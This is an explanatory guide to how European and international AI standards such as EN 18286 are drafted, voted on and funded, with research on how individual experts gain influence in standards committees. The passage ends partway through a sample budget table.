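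The convenor arranges and chairs meetings, looks for consensus and reports the group's recommendations to the committee. Before appointing or reappointing a convenor, committees must now hold an open call for candidates lasting at least six weeks. If only one person stands, no ballot is necessary, so incumbents will probably often continue, but the call gives other experts a regular chance to stand.

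The committee secretary, also called the committee manager, prepares agendas, circulates documents, records decisions and advises officers on procedure. The secretary must post decisions online within 48 hours of a meeting and issue minutes within four weeks. The national body that holds the secretariat provides the secretary, so the job is often salaried. ANSI's *ISO/IEC JTC 1 Information Technology* lists Heather Benko, an associate director at ANSI, as SC 42's secretary. The job suits someone who wants to work on standards full-time, but the secretary may not use it to promote a technical or national view.

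A chair runs the full committee and has no vote. Diab has chaired SC 42 since it began, so the nine-year limit should rule out another extension when his term ends in December 2027. Head office asks the secretariat for its plans a year before a chair's term ends, so the search for SC 42's second chair should begin around now. The new rules encourage secretariats to consider candidates from other countries.

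The head of delegation speaks for the country at plenaries. The US head also helps prepare US positions beforehand and reports back to the national committee. INCITS bars a chair or convenor from leading the US delegation to their own group or its parent, since they would have to stay neutral and argue for US positions at the same meeting.

The European Commission also uses outside consultants, known as HAS consultants (short for "harmonised standards"), to assess whether JTC 21's drafts meet its request and the law behind it. The consultants need technical knowledge and a close understanding of the legal text. They have no vote, but the working group needs to fix the problems they identify if it wants the Commission to cite the standard.

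### How much time the work takes

National membership can take fairly little time. If ART/1 meets four times a year, and a member spends one day preparing for each meeting and one day attending it, the work takes about eight days a year. A member who reads more than a few of the drafts will need much longer.

Working groups add their own meetings and reading. The workload is also uneven, because ballots and comment periods have deadlines that can clash with members' other work. Many committee ballots in the United States last 14 days, so a member there might have two weeks to read a long draft, agree comments with colleagues and vote. In a quiet month, she might just read a few emails and attend a call. Members can also do less. INCITS describes participation in its AI committee as ranging from monitoring to full technical work on drafts.

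Editors and convenors have less choice about their workload, because a draft stalls when they stop working on it. INCITS asks American candidates for chair and convenor posts for a statement from their management accepting the extra work, costs and duties. An engineer should settle this with her employer before she volunteers, and should ask the previous holder how many hours the post took. Complaints of "call fatigue" in SC 42 suggest that it may take more time than the meeting calendar shows.

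### Useful knowledge and training

BSI requires committee members to have relevant knowledge or experience, but considers familiarity with standards desirable rather than essential. It also asks for patience, careful listening and a willingness to compromise. Members need these qualities because even a good proposal fails if its author can't persuade people with different interests.

People who know how to measure things are at least as useful to a committee as people who know machine learning. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* called for specialists in those two areas when JTC 21 still planned to cover them in a single standard with logging, transparency and human oversight. A model developer may know that accuracy falls when the lighting in a picture changes, but a standard also needs to say which images to test, how many, and what result counts as a failure,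 and a testing specialist can supply those details.

Safety engineers can trace how a fault leads to an injury, which matters for SC 42's functional safety work and for AI in machinery or medical devices. Lawyers can tell a JTC 21 group whether its wording covers what the AI Act requires. Drafting skill is useful in every group because a single word can change what a standard requires. INCITS, for example, counts a change from "shall" to "should" as a substantive change to an American standard. Few people have all these skills, and a newcomer needs to be very good at only one of them and know enough about the others to follow the discussion.

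Most training is in procedure. BSI recommends that applicants read BS 0, its standard on how to make standards, before they fill in the application form, and it expects members to attend sessions relevant to their role. ISO planned introductory webinars on the new Directives for July 2026. In 2022 the Alan Turing Institute, BSI and the National Physical Laboratory launched Britain's AI Standards Hub, which has offered online courses on AI standards and a searchable database of them. The database is useful for finding overlapping standards before proposing a new clause.

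## How a draft becomes a standard

An expert's wording appears in the published standard only if it gets through several rounds of comment and at least one vote by national bodies. ISO and IEC share one sequence of stages, while CEN and CENELEC use a shorter one. If the European Commission has requested the standard, the Commission's consultants also check the draft against the law.

### The international stages

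SC 42's projects follow these stages under the 2026 ISO/IEC Directives.

| Stage | Who acts | What they receive | What comes out | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national body, committee or category A liaison, among others, proposes; full members vote | A form justifying the project, with an outline or first draft | A registered project with a leader and a working group | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens the ballot |
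| Preparatory | Experts in the working group | The outline or first draft | A working draft (WD) that the group agrees on | No fixed period |
| Committee | National bodies and liaisons comment | A committee draft (CD) | A text that the full members agree on | 8 to 16 weeks a round |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote and comment | An enquiry draft (DIS) | A vote, and comments to answer | 12 weeks |
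| Approval | All national bodies vote | A final draft (FDIS) | An approved or rejected text | 6 weeks |
| Publication | ISO and IEC head office | The approved text | An international standard | 6 weeks |

A committee can study an immature subject as a preliminary work item before anyone proposes a project. If the committee doesn't turn the item into a proposal within 24 months, head office cancels it.

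A new project needs approval from two-thirds of the full members voting. In a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of those in favour must also commit experts. If the vote passes but too few countries commit experts, the proposer can ask for another four weeks to find more. An expert with an idea for a new standard therefore needs people in at least four other countries who are willing to work on it.

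Countries make most of their technical comments at the committee stage. The secretariat compiles the comments within four weeks of the deadline, and the committee must answer all of them, though it can reject any. Liaison organisations' comments get the same treatment. The chair decides when the members have reached consensus and, if in doubt, can rely on a two-thirds vote. The chair can skip this stage if the working group already agrees, but then most countries comment for the first time at the enquiry stage.

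A draft that passes the enquiry without needing technical changes goes straight to publication. Otherwise, the group usually revises it and the national bodies vote on a final draft, whose technical content can no longer change. Head office keeps any comments made at that stage for the next edition.

The default comment and voting periods add up to 38 weeks. After the enquiry closes, revision, the final vote and publication can take 40 weeks, including six weeks for the final vote. Drafting and answering comments account for most of the remaining time. A project must reach the approval stage within 36 months of registration, with one possible extension of up to 12 months. ISO automatically cancels projects that miss the limit.

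### "Shall", "should" and "may"

Much of the argument over a draft is about whether a sentence should use "shall", "should" or "may". To claim conformity, a company must do what the "shall" sentences describe, but it doesn't have to follow the "should" sentences. "May" gives permission, for example to keep records electronically instead of on paper.

Drafters use "can" for a possibility, which ordinary English often expresses with "may". For instance, the October 2025 draft of EN 18286 notes that further national requirements "can apply". European drafters follow much the same conventions as international drafters, because CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 3* (2019) is a modified version of the ISO/IEC drafting rules.

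A sentence's place in the document also affects whether it is a requirement, because an annex marked "informative" contains none. The same draft of EN 18286, published by iTeh Standards, put its procedures for consulting people about fundamental rights in an informative annex. A provider could ignore those procedures and still conform if it met the main clauses.

A requirement that uses "shall" is compulsory, but it may still be impossible to audit. For example, two auditors could disagree about whether a company has met the requirement "The provider shall take appropriate measures". A useful requirement specifies something an auditor can ask to see.

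### An invented example: turning a "should" into a "shall"

Suppose the engineer in Leeds reads this sentence in a European draft: "The provider should test the system for foreseeable misuse." She persuades BSI's committee to object, and BSI enters the comment on the standard form during the enquiry. The draft, comment and replies below are invented.

| Field on the form | Entry |
|---|---|
| Country | GB |
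| Place in the draft | Clause 7.3, paragraph 2 |
| Type of comment | Technical |
| Comment | A provider that runs no tests can still claim conformity. An auditor cannot tell which misuse the provider should have foreseen. |
| Proposed change | "The provider shall test the system for all foreseeable misuse before release and after every change." |
| Observations of the secretariat | Accept in principle. Nobody can verify "all", and "every change" would include corrections to spelling. Discuss revised wording at the meeting. |

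The editor suggests the answer in the last row. Another country has asked to keep "should", because small companies could not afford to repeat every test after each software update. At the meeting, the British expert gives up "all" and "every change". The other country accepts a requirement limited to misuse that could cause serious harm. The group agrees on this text:

> The provider shall document the reasonably foreseeable misuse of the AI system. Before release, and after any change that can affect the result, the provider shall test the system against each documented misuse that can seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider shall record the method, the pass criterion and the result of each test. If a test would endanger people, the provider may use a documented analysis instead.

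An auditor can now ask for the list of misuses, choose one and look for the test record. If the record is missing, the provider doesn't conform. The new text still has a weakness, because the provider writes the list and sets the pass criteria. A provider that imagines few misuses will have few tests to run. The engineer could try to fix this in the next edition by proposing a method for compiling the list.

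### The European stages

A national body, a committee, the Commission or a European trade or scientific organisation can propose a European standard. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), at least five national bodies must commit to take part. Once the project begins, national bodies normally can't publish conflicting standards.

In JTC 21, a working group writes the draft and sends successive versions to the full committee. This stage has no fixed length. Organisations with observer status can send experts to the group, and the consumer body ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The committee's chair decides when the draft has enough support to move to the next stage. If the level of support is in doubt, the national bodies can decide by majority vote.

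The enquiry then lasts 12 weeks, or 16 if a national body asks for more time before the enquiry starts. National bodies receive the draft, collect comments from the public in their countries, and vote. JTC 21 must decide how to respond to each comment. It can give that work to the working group but must approve the results. People who commented should be able to join any meeting about the comments, for instance online.

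The revised text goes to a Formal Vote, which lasts eight weeks. National bodies can't make a vote conditional on changes, and those voting against must give reasons. After a positive vote, normally only obvious editorial errors can be corrected, though the technical boards can approve a limited technical correction to prevent a defective standard. National bodies then usually have six months to publish the standard.

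Under the ordinary rules, a committee can skip the Formal Vote only if the enquiry vote was positive and it has accepted no technical changes. The October 2025 measures relaxed this for the AI Act standards. The engineer's change from "should" to "shall" is technical, so under the ordinary rules it would require a Formal Vote.

### How the Commission's consultants assess a draft

The Commission's consultants assess a requested standard while it is still a draft, so that committees can find legal problems before they finish it. The steps below come from CENELEC's *HAS assessment process (Innovative process)*, dated March 2024. CEN probably follows much the same process, since the two share a management centre.

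Before the enquiry, staff at the management centre have 15 working days to check the draft. The committee then has four weeks to revise it, and the consultant has 35 days to assess it. The same steps come before the Formal Vote. If everyone uses the full time, the two rounds take 24 weeks, longer than the enquiry and the Formal Vote together. The consultant also assesses the draft during the enquiry, but this doesn't delay the vote.

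The consultant can reach one of three conclusions:

- **Compliant:** if the Commission agrees, it can normally cite the standard.
- **Conditional compliance:** the only problem is the date of another standard that the draft relies on.
- **Lack of compliance:** the Commission probably can't cite the standard without changes, though it can sometimes cite it with a notice.

Conditional compliance could matter for JTC 21's drafts because they depend on one another. A harmonised standard can cite another draft as part of its requirements only if the two are at the same stage and go forward together. The logging draft is behind the risk management draft that cites it, so JTC 21 may have to delay the risk management draft or change the reference.

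A finding of "lack of compliance" before the Formal Vote suspends the vote. The committee then has four weeks to decide whether to ask for a meeting, challenge the finding, or both. A challenge must make a specific objection, such as that the consultant misread a legal requirement or interfered in the drafting, and a reply takes up to 21 days. If the committee fixes the problems within seven weeks, the vote can start. Otherwise the draft needs another 35-day assessment.

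When these steps fail, the technical board can remove the standard's link to the law, temporarily or permanently, or abandon the project. Without the link, companies can still use the standard, but following it gives them no presumption of conformity.

The consultants may explain their comments but may not write text or help the group reach consensus. Someone in the group has to turn a legal objection into wording that countries will accept, so an expert who understands both the law and the draft is valuable at this point.

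### How national votes are counted

An ISO/IEC enquiry draft or final draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by full members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. Votes from other national bodies count only towards the limit on negative votes. The count excludes abstentions and negative votes without technical comments.

In a hypothetical ballot on an SC 42 draft, 27 full members vote yes, nine vote no and four abstain. Among other national bodies, six vote yes and one votes no. The full members' support is 27 out of 36, or 75%. Negative votes are ten out of 43, or 23.3%, so the draft passes.

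If two full members switch from yes to no, support among full members is still high enough, at 25 out of 36, or 69.4%. But negative votes rise to 12 out of 43, or 27.9%, and the draft fails. If those two countries gave no technical reasons, their votes would be excluded. Negative votes would then be 10 out of 41, or 24.4%, and the draft would pass. An expert who wants her country's objection to count should make sure it includes technical comments.

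In Europe, the vote on a draft depends on population as well as the number of countries in favour. CEN requires the support of at least 55% of the countries voting, and those in favour must have at least 65% of the voting countries' total population. CENELEC instead requires a simple majority of countries and at least 71% of weighted votes, with weights from three for Malta to 29 for Germany. A joint committee follows the rules of whichever body leads the project; EN 18286, for example, went to CEN's members.

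For standards the Commission has requested, CEN counts the votes twice, once with all 34 members and once with only the 29 from the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). This follows a 2022 EU regulation, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy*. The table uses the 2026 population figures and assumes every country votes.

| Countries voting no | All members: countries in favour | All members: population in favour | EEA only: countries in favour | EEA only: population in favour | Result |
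|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France | 32 of 34 | 75.8% | 27 of 29 | 66.7% | Passes |
| Germany, France, Italy | 31 of 34 | 66.4% | 26 of 29 | 53.7% | Pending |
| Germany, France, Italy, Spain | 30 of 34 | 58.6% | 25 of 29 | 43.0% | Fails |

Four large countries can therefore defeat a draft that 88% of the members support. If the full membership approves a text but the EEA countries don't, the result is pending. If this happens at the Formal Vote, JTC 21 has two weeks to discuss the matter before it goes to the technical boards. If they can't agree, the EEA members decide by weighted vote. If it happens at the enquiry, CEN-CENELEC advises committees to go on to a Formal Vote and use the time before it to resolve the disagreement.

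A text passes if the EEA countries approve it, even if the full membership doesn't. Britain is outside the EEA, so BSI can't block a requested standard that the EEA countries approve. The engineer in Leeds is more likely to affect the text through a good comment than through her country's vote.

### Other causes of delay

Repeated rounds of comments can use up much of the time that ISO allows. After each unsuccessful committee draft, the committee can take up to 12 weeks after a meeting to circulate another version, on top of the eight weeks for comments and four weeks to compile them. Three such rounds would take almost 17 months, not counting the wait for meetings. Two full members can force a meeting if they disagree with a plan to move the draft forward.

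A group that keeps objecting can't necessarily stop the work. Under the ISO/IEC rules, opposition counts as sustained only if members raise it at a meeting with minutes. The chair must try in good faith to resolve the objection but can record it and continue, and the objectors can appeal.

After a failed ISO enquiry, the committee can hold another eight-week vote on a revised text, return to the committee stage, cancel the project or turn it into a technical specification. A technical specification can contain requirements and is meant for subjects where agreement on a full standard is not yet possible. In Europe a committee can hold a second enquiry but not a third. According to CEN, its committees can also request a second Formal Vote on a harmonised standard by simple majority vote. A European technical specification can't serve as a harmonised standard for the AI Act, because only a full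 European Standard can.

Disputes over scope can be harder to settle than disputes over one clause. For example, if JTC 21 had decided that its risk management standard should also cover risks to the company itself, the experts would have had to reconsider what counts as a risk throughout the document. In ISO, expanding a project's scope needs support from two-thirds of the full members voting. A European group also has to stay within the Commission's request.

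### How EN 18286 became a standard

The history of EN 18286 shows how quickly the later stages can go:

- **May 2024:** The Commission's AI Office indicates that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't fully match the Act, according to Smith. JTC 21 develops a separate text.
- **10 September 2025:** The draft is due to enter its enquiry, but isn't ready, as iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* shows.
- **30 October 2025:** The 12-week enquiry begins, seven weeks late.
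- **22 January 2026:** The enquiry closes.
- **20 February 2026:** DIN (2026) publishes the German version for public comment until 20 April.
- **11 June 2026:** The Formal Vote closes.
- **12 July 2026:** CEN-CENELEC adopts the standard.
- **23 July 2026:** BSI announces the British edition in BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026).
- **14 October 2026:** The Commission cites it in the Official Journal.

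The standard took just under a year from the start of the enquiry to citation. It came out about six months before 31 January 2027, the date the catalogue had once forecast. JTC 21's standard on datasets has moved more slowly. It entered its enquiry in November 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC's annual report, but was still a draft in July 2026.

If the Formal Vote on EN 18286 lasted the standard eight weeks, it opened on 16 April, 12 weeks after the enquiry closed. The checks before a Formal Vote can take 12 weeks, and JTC 21 also had to answer the enquiry comments. The two tasks must have overlapped, or the checks must have taken less than 12 weeks.

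Given that timing, the German public comment period ended four days after the Formal Vote opened. The text was already fixed by then, so comments made in those last few days could at most have influenced how DIN voted. Members of the German mirror committee could comment months earlier, during the European enquiry.

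## How individual experts gain influence over the text

Once a draft reaches its final vote, its technical content can no longer change, so an expert has to influence it while the working group is still writing. She can supply the first draft, edit the text, offer replacement wording, attend every meeting, win over other countries in advance, or keep up an objection.

Most of the evidence on these tactics comes from communications standards, where researchers could study attendance lists, drafts and emails. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) found little research even there beyond case studies. An early exception, Weiss and Sirbu (1990), examined which technical proposals succeed and drew attention to the market power of their backers. Later studies followed individual authors and company representatives.

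### Supplying the first draft

Working groups tend to discuss the text they are given. Whoever writes the first draft chooses the headings, the definitions and what to leave out, and anyone who wants something different has to persuade the group to change it. In SC 42, a project proposal comes with an outline or a first draft, so whoever proposes the project often has this advantage.

Many first drafts are never published, though. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a voluntary organisation that writes many of the internet's standards, lets anyone submit one. In *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, Simcoe and Waguespack (2009) studied drafts from 2000 to 2003 that had two to five authors. The IETF published 6.9% of the drafts that people submitted independently and 46.8% of those from its working groups. Much of that gap probably arises because working groups often commission drafts on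 subjects they already want to cover.

Simcoe and Waguespack also tested whether an author's name matters. IETF staff announced each new draft by email, and in the rush before meetings they sometimes typed "et al." instead of the full list of authors. Readers could still find every name on the draft's first page. They compared drafts where "et al." hid the name of a current or former working group chair with drafts where it hid other names.

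For drafts that people submitted on their own, having a chair as an author raised the chance of publication by about 10 percentage points, from a base of 5.5%. Hiding the chair's name removed 6.6 of those points, or about two-thirds. *Status, Quality, and Attention*, the version published in 2011, instead attributes up to three-quarters of the gap between high- and low-status authors to their names. Drafts that showed the chair's name also came up on more mailing lists, which suggests that a known name mainly gets people to read a proposal.

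Only 127 of these drafts had a chair whose name was hidden, so the estimate is rough. When the researchers also accounted for the authors' earlier publications, the effect of hiding a chair's name disappeared, but hiding a well-published author's name still hurt the draft. Readers may have responded more to an author's track record than to the title of chair. Hiding names made no measurable difference for drafts that a working group had already taken on.

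A newcomer with an idea for an AI standard should look for an established co-author or get a group to adopt the work early. This support matters more in SC 42 because five countries must commit experts to a new project, and people in those countries have to read the proposal first.

### Editing the text

At a meeting, the other experts react to the answers the editor has suggested. When they agree on a principle but run out of time to word it, the editor usually writes the sentence. The group checks the next version, so the editor can't openly add personal views. But several wordings may fit what the group agreed, and the editor chooses among them.

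*Social Capital for Hire?* (Dokko and Rosenkopf, 2010), a study of the committees that set US wireless standards for the Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA), treats editorship as a sign of influence. Dokko and Rosenkopf reason that the editor is typically the document's author, controls its wording and is likely to include content that suits the editor's employer. That sounds right, but they didn't compare the texts, so their study can show which companies obtained editorships but not how much those editors changed.

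Chairing a committee seems to matter less than editing. Companies whose staff chaired or vice-chaired a committee had no clear advantage on either of the study's two measures of influence, once the researchers accounted for attendance and other factors. An expert who wants particular content in an AI standard should probably seek the editor's role before the convenor's, which also requires neutrality.

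SC 42 has sometimes had more projects than editors, which gives a reliable volunteer a fair chance of getting such a job.

### Offering replacement wording

An expert who objects to a draft has more influence if she also supplies a sentence that deals with the objection. The editor can then put that sentence straight to the meeting instead of having to work out a solution. The expert also gets to define the compromise, because the others will start from her wording.

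In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2010) gives a reason why this works. In his model, each committee member backs a different proposal, and the member with the best one can offer concessions to win the others' agreement. The committee wastes time only when members want different outcomes and concessions are also inefficient, meaning that the member who makes a concession loses more than the others gain.

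Good replacement wording addresses one side's objection while requiring the other side to give up little. In the invented example of the misuse test, limiting retests to changes that could affect the result removed most of the cost to small companies but kept most of the protection, so both sides could accept the new wording.

People from outside industry may find such bargains harder to strike. Simcoe found that IETF standards with an academic or non-profit author took about five months longer, after allowing for ordinary publishing delays. He suggests that these authors usually work on only one or two standards, so they can't offer support on one text in return for support on another. The difference fell to three months, and was no longer statistically significant, when he compared drafts within the same working group. This evidence is weak, but an AI researcher who follows two or three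 related drafts will at least have more to offer than someone who cares about a single clause.

### Attending every meeting

Regular members know why the group chose a phrase, which proposals it has already rejected and who is likely to object. They are also in the room when someone asks for a volunteer to redraft a clause overnight.

Dokko and Rosenkopf used attendance lists covering 2,187 participants at 936 TIA meetings between 1991 and 2000. For each year, they scored companies on how often their representatives attended meetings with representatives of other companies, giving the best-connected company 100. They then compared the scores with two measures of a company's influence: the number of projects that involved its patents and the number edited by its staff.

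A score ten points higher was associated with about a third more patent-related projects and about four-fifths more editorships. The average company had only 0.16 of each per year, so these increases are small in absolute terms. Companies that sent the same people year after year also had more projects involving their patents, though not more editorships.

The researchers also tracked 301 cases in which a participant moved from one company to another. Hiring well-connected people raised the new employer's score, even after accounting for their patents. The effect was modest, with an increase of one standard deviation in new hires' connections adding about 1.2 points, compared with an average score of 9.7. The effect was smaller if the company already sent several people to the same meetings. The old employer didn't consistently lose influence. An expert's contacts therefore seem to belong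 at least partly to the expert, who can take them to a new job.

None of this proves that attendance causes influence. A company might send people to more meetings, hire well-connected engineers and file more patents all because it is preparing to promote its technology. Regular TIA participants spent four or five days a month together away from their offices, sharing meals as well as meetings, which gave them plenty of chances to build trust but didn't guarantee it.

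The small groups meant to finish JTC 21's most delayed drafts were for experts who were already active. Video meetings, which are common in SC 42, make regular attendance cheaper but offer fewer chances for private conversation.

### Winning support before the meeting

In the TIA, each member company had one vote, no matter how many people it sent. Some sent as many as 13 to a single meeting but still needed other companies' support. Representatives often arranged that support in private conversations, where they agreed to back one another's standards. One representative told Dokko and Rosenkopf that colleagues commonly admitted in these conversations that they didn't believe the position their employer paid them to defend. Such admissions help an expert work out who might accept a compromise.

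Existing business ties also shape alliances. A TIA engineer told the researchers that "coalitions often reflect trading relationships outside of the committee, but trust eases consensus". Network operators had the most bargaining power because they bought the other companies' equipment. But the study's main results didn't change when the researchers accounted for which companies were operators, so personal contacts seem to have mattered too.

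In SC 42 and JTC 21, an expert needs the support of national bodies. The engineer in Leeds could send her proposed sentence to the editor and to experts in Germany, Ireland and France a few weeks before the comment deadline. They might tell her that a term has a different legal meaning in their country, or that a local company will object. She can fix such problems before anyone has taken a public position. The experts who support her sentence can then ask their own mirror committees to submit the same comment.

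At the meeting, the editor sees a request from four countries instead of one, which is harder to dismiss as a personal preference. Those countries' votes could also matter in a close ballot later. But an expert's private promise doesn't bind their national body, so the engineer should ask whether the mirror committee has agreed and who on it disagrees.

### Holding out as a war of attrition

Consensus rules also give experts some power to delay. Farrell and Simcoe quote an account of the IETF in which "a single vocal individual or small group" can hold back a working group's progress. The IETF had no good way to deal with such people without also silencing those with a genuine reason to reopen a decision.

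Economists call this kind of contest a war of attrition. Two sides want different outcomes, waiting hurts both, and the first to give up loses. Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, used this idea to compare committees with markets in which companies choose technologies without consulting each other. They concluded that committees are more likely to get everyone onto the same standard but take longer on average. When the two sides are evenly matched, tossing a coin at the start would be better still, since the two standards are equally good and nobody has to wait.

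*Wars of Attrition* (Levin, 2004) derives how long the two sides hold out. Suppose a company and a research institute disagree about whether an outside laboratory must test a system. Each month of delay lowers each side's payoff by 1 unit, and winning is worth 12 units more than losing. The company is indifferent between waiting and giving up only if the institute's chance of conceding that month, multiplied by 12, equals the 1 unit lost by waiting. The institute must therefore have a 1/12 chance of conceding each month. The company would always wait if that chance were higher, and would give up at once if it were lower.

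In general, a side concedes at the rate c/g, where c is the other side's monthly cost of delay and g is the other side's gain from winning. In the example, both sides concede at a rate of 1/12 a month. The rates add up to 1/6, so the expected delay is six months, and the dispute has a 14% chance of lasting more than a year. Each side expects to spend 6 units for an even chance of winning 12, so its expected cost equals its expected gain.

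### Why the side with lower costs may not win

By the same formula, the side harmed less by delay loses, even though it seems obvious that it should win. The table shows the effect of changing one number.

| Case | Company concedes, per month | Institute concedes, per month | Expected delay | Chance the institute wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides have a cost of 1 and a gain of 12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 6 months | 50% |
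| The institute's cost rises to 3 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 3 months | 75% |
| The company's gain rises to 24 instead | 1/12 | 1/24 | 8 months | 67% |

In the second case the institute pays three times as much for each month of delay, yet it usually wins. At that cost, it will stay in the dispute only if the company is likely to concede soon, so the company's rate of conceding has to be higher. Levin calls this result odd and points out that the game has other solutions, including one where the institute gives up immediately because it expects the company never to, and one where the company does so because it expects the same of the institute. Costs and gains alone don't determine which solution occurs, because each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

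A small change to the model makes the outcome more predictable. Suppose each side has a 5% chance of being the kind that never gives up. With the costs in the second case, under Levin's formula, the institute concedes at the very start 86% of the time. If people instead believe the institute has a 40% chance of being that kind, while the company's figure stays at 5%, the institute never concedes at the start and the company does so 22% of the time. A reputation for persistence can therefore make up for higher costs.

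Myatt (2005) goes further in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, finding that if each side knows only its own gain from winning, the side believed to be weaker almost always gives up at once, even if it cares more about winning. This extreme result holds only when there is a very small chance that an opponent will never give up. Evenly matched sides still fight.

A lone AI researcher opposing a large company often looks like the weaker side. She can counter this by showing that her employer has committed her time for the whole project, that other countries share her objection, and that she has followed through on earlier objections. She also needs to choose her objections carefully, because if she fights over every clause and usually gives way, the group will expect her to give way on the important ones too.

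### Does commercial conflict cause delay?

The model predicts longer disputes when the sides have more at stake, and Simcoe tested this on 2,601 IETF drafts from 1993 to 2003. He measured commercial interest by the share of people on each working group's mailing list who wrote from company email domains, and called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

Technical difficulty could also slow a draft down, so Simcoe needed a comparison. The IETF publishes some informational or experimental documents through the same process as its standards, but without its endorsement. Companies have little reason to fight over them. Simcoe measured how much more the standards slowed down than these documents as commercial participation rose.

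Each additional percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took. Participation rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, which implies about eight extra months for a typical standard. Comparing drafts within the same working group lowered the estimate to 5.4 days, while a method meant to correct for contested standards that authors had turned into informational documents raised it to 12.3. All three estimates found a delay, but its size is uncertain.

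In Farrell and Simcoe's version of the model, delay can be useful. The side with the better proposal holds out longer, so the committee chooses that proposal. They warn that this may be too optimistic, because small companies often need a standard sooner than large ones and may give up for that reason. An expert therefore shouldn't assume that the last person still objecting has the best argument.

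### How far the results apply to AI

Communications standards often force a choice between technologies, because a phone and a network have to use the same signals. The owner of the chosen technology can earn a lot of money. Handset makers have paid Qualcomm billions of dollars in royalties since a 1993 wireless standard used its patents. Disputes over AI standards on management and testing are more often about how strict a requirement should be, and groups can usually compromise. The war of attrition fits AI disputes best when the question has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a company may test its own system.

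The model also assumes that both sides would rather have either standard than none, which may not be true in AI. A company that expects a standard to bring new costs might welcome a delay, and in Levin's terms a side that benefits from delay never gives up. Other companies want the AI Act standards in time for December 2027, so each month of delay hurts them. An expert needs to know which kind of company she is dealing with before she tries to outwait it.

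In Europe, an outside body can also end the dispute. Farrell and Simcoe show that a neutral party can improve on a long war of attrition by breaking the deadlock, even without knowing which proposal is better. One of their examples is a government agency that will make the choice itself if the industry doesn't agree by a deadline. The Commission's power to write common specifications works in a similar way, so an expert who blocks a JTC 21 draft for too long risks getting the Commission's text instead.

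The findings about attendance and personal contacts probably carry over better, because they depend on people meeting repeatedly rather than on wireless technology. But TIA companies cast their own votes, whereas an SC 42 expert also has to persuade a national committee. The IETF and TIA data are also more than 20 years old, from when far fewer meetings took place by video.

### How a good proposal can still fail

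An expert who does all this can still be outvoted, even by her own national body. Other people can rewrite a clause after the group accepts it. IETF drafts often went through five or even ten revisions before publication, and a few went through 30 or more. In JTC 21, the text can change later in response to national comments or to satisfy the Commission's consultants. A revision may keep a clause's heading but drop the word that made it enforceable, so an expert has to compare each new version with the last.

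Many people run out of time before a standard is finished. The average IETF standard in Simcoe's data took 774 days from first submission to final revision, and an SC 42 project can take three years or more. A company can send a colleague when its representative is ill or changes jobs. An expert working alone should find someone in another country who understands her clause well enough to defend it at a meeting she can't attend.

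## Who pays for experts to take part

Standards bodies don't normally pay the people who write the text, although defending a clause through several years of revisions costs money. The IEC had 157 staff at the end of 2025 and about 30,000 experts in its committees and groups. Volunteers head most of its committees (IEC, 2026), but "volunteer" only means that the IEC doesn't pay them.

### How standards bodies earn their money

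ISO and IEC get most of their income from national members' fees and sales of standards. The sales figures below include royalties from national bodies and other sellers. The figures for ISO come from its *Shaping the future through standards*.

| Income, in millions of Swiss francs | ISO, 2024 | IEC, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership fees | 22.6 | 13.2 |
| Sales and royalties | 22.0 | 17.2 |
| Other | 5.3 | 5.7 |
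| Total | 49.9 | 36.1 |

Sales of standards bring in 44% of ISO's income and 48% of IEC's. Both bodies probably depend on sales more than that, because national bodies also sell standards and can use the proceeds to pay their membership fees. The experts who wrote the standards get no share of the money, but some of it goes back to the national bodies. In 2025 the IEC paid its national committees 11.8 million francs in royalties.

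The IEC made an operating loss of 3.4 million francs in 2025, its third in a row. The first business risk it lists is that standards might become free of charge.

### The Public.Resource.Org judgment

That risk became more serious in Europe on 5 March 2024, when the EU Court of Justice decided a case about access to harmonised standards. Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know had asked the European Commission for copies of harmonised standards adopted by CEN, and the Commission had refused under a rule that protects commercial interests, including copyright. According to *CJEU Case C-588/21 P / Judgment* (2024), a case summary by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), the dispute was about whether the public interest in disclosure overrides that protection. The court ruled that it does, because harmonised standards form part of EU law.

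CEN and CENELEC responded that the standards are still under copyright, which can limit how people reproduce them. The applicants' lawyers argued that national bodies could no longer sell the standards and that the whole system needed a "full reset", according to Euronews' *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding* (2024). A national body could keep its copyright and still lose the customers who only want to read the text. In *Is it really all about the money?*, an article on the judgment, the legal scholar Olia Kanevskaia expects profound consequences for the European bodies because they use sales to finance their work.

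The Court's reasoning implies that the public should have free access to EN 18286, which the Commission has cited. The judgment doesn't make ISO/IEC 42001 free, because it is not a harmonised standard. Nor does the judgment give the public access to the drafts.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on standardisation that would legally require free access to standards developed under EU law. People would be able to read them in dedicated repositories, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree to the proposal.

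Free access would save an independent expert some money on documents, but she could end up paying more if national bodies raise their committee fees to make up for lost sales. In a statement published as EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), small-business organisations warned that free access will create new costs and asked the EU not to cover them by cutting support for small firms' experts.

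### What a year of participation costs

An active expert needs time, a place on a national committee, travel money, and copies of published standards. Draft standards often refer to other standards, which the expert may have to buy.

Travel is hard to avoid in JTC 21 because its plenary meetings take place in person and move from country to country. The February 2024 plenary was in Microsoft's Dublin office and the next was at the university in Bath (European Commission, 2025).

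Suppose the engineer in Leeds joins a JTC 21 working group. The budget below is in euros for comparison with EU grants. All the prices are round assumptions, including the committee fee, which each national body sets for itself.

| Cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| National committee work | 8 days at €500 | €4,000 |
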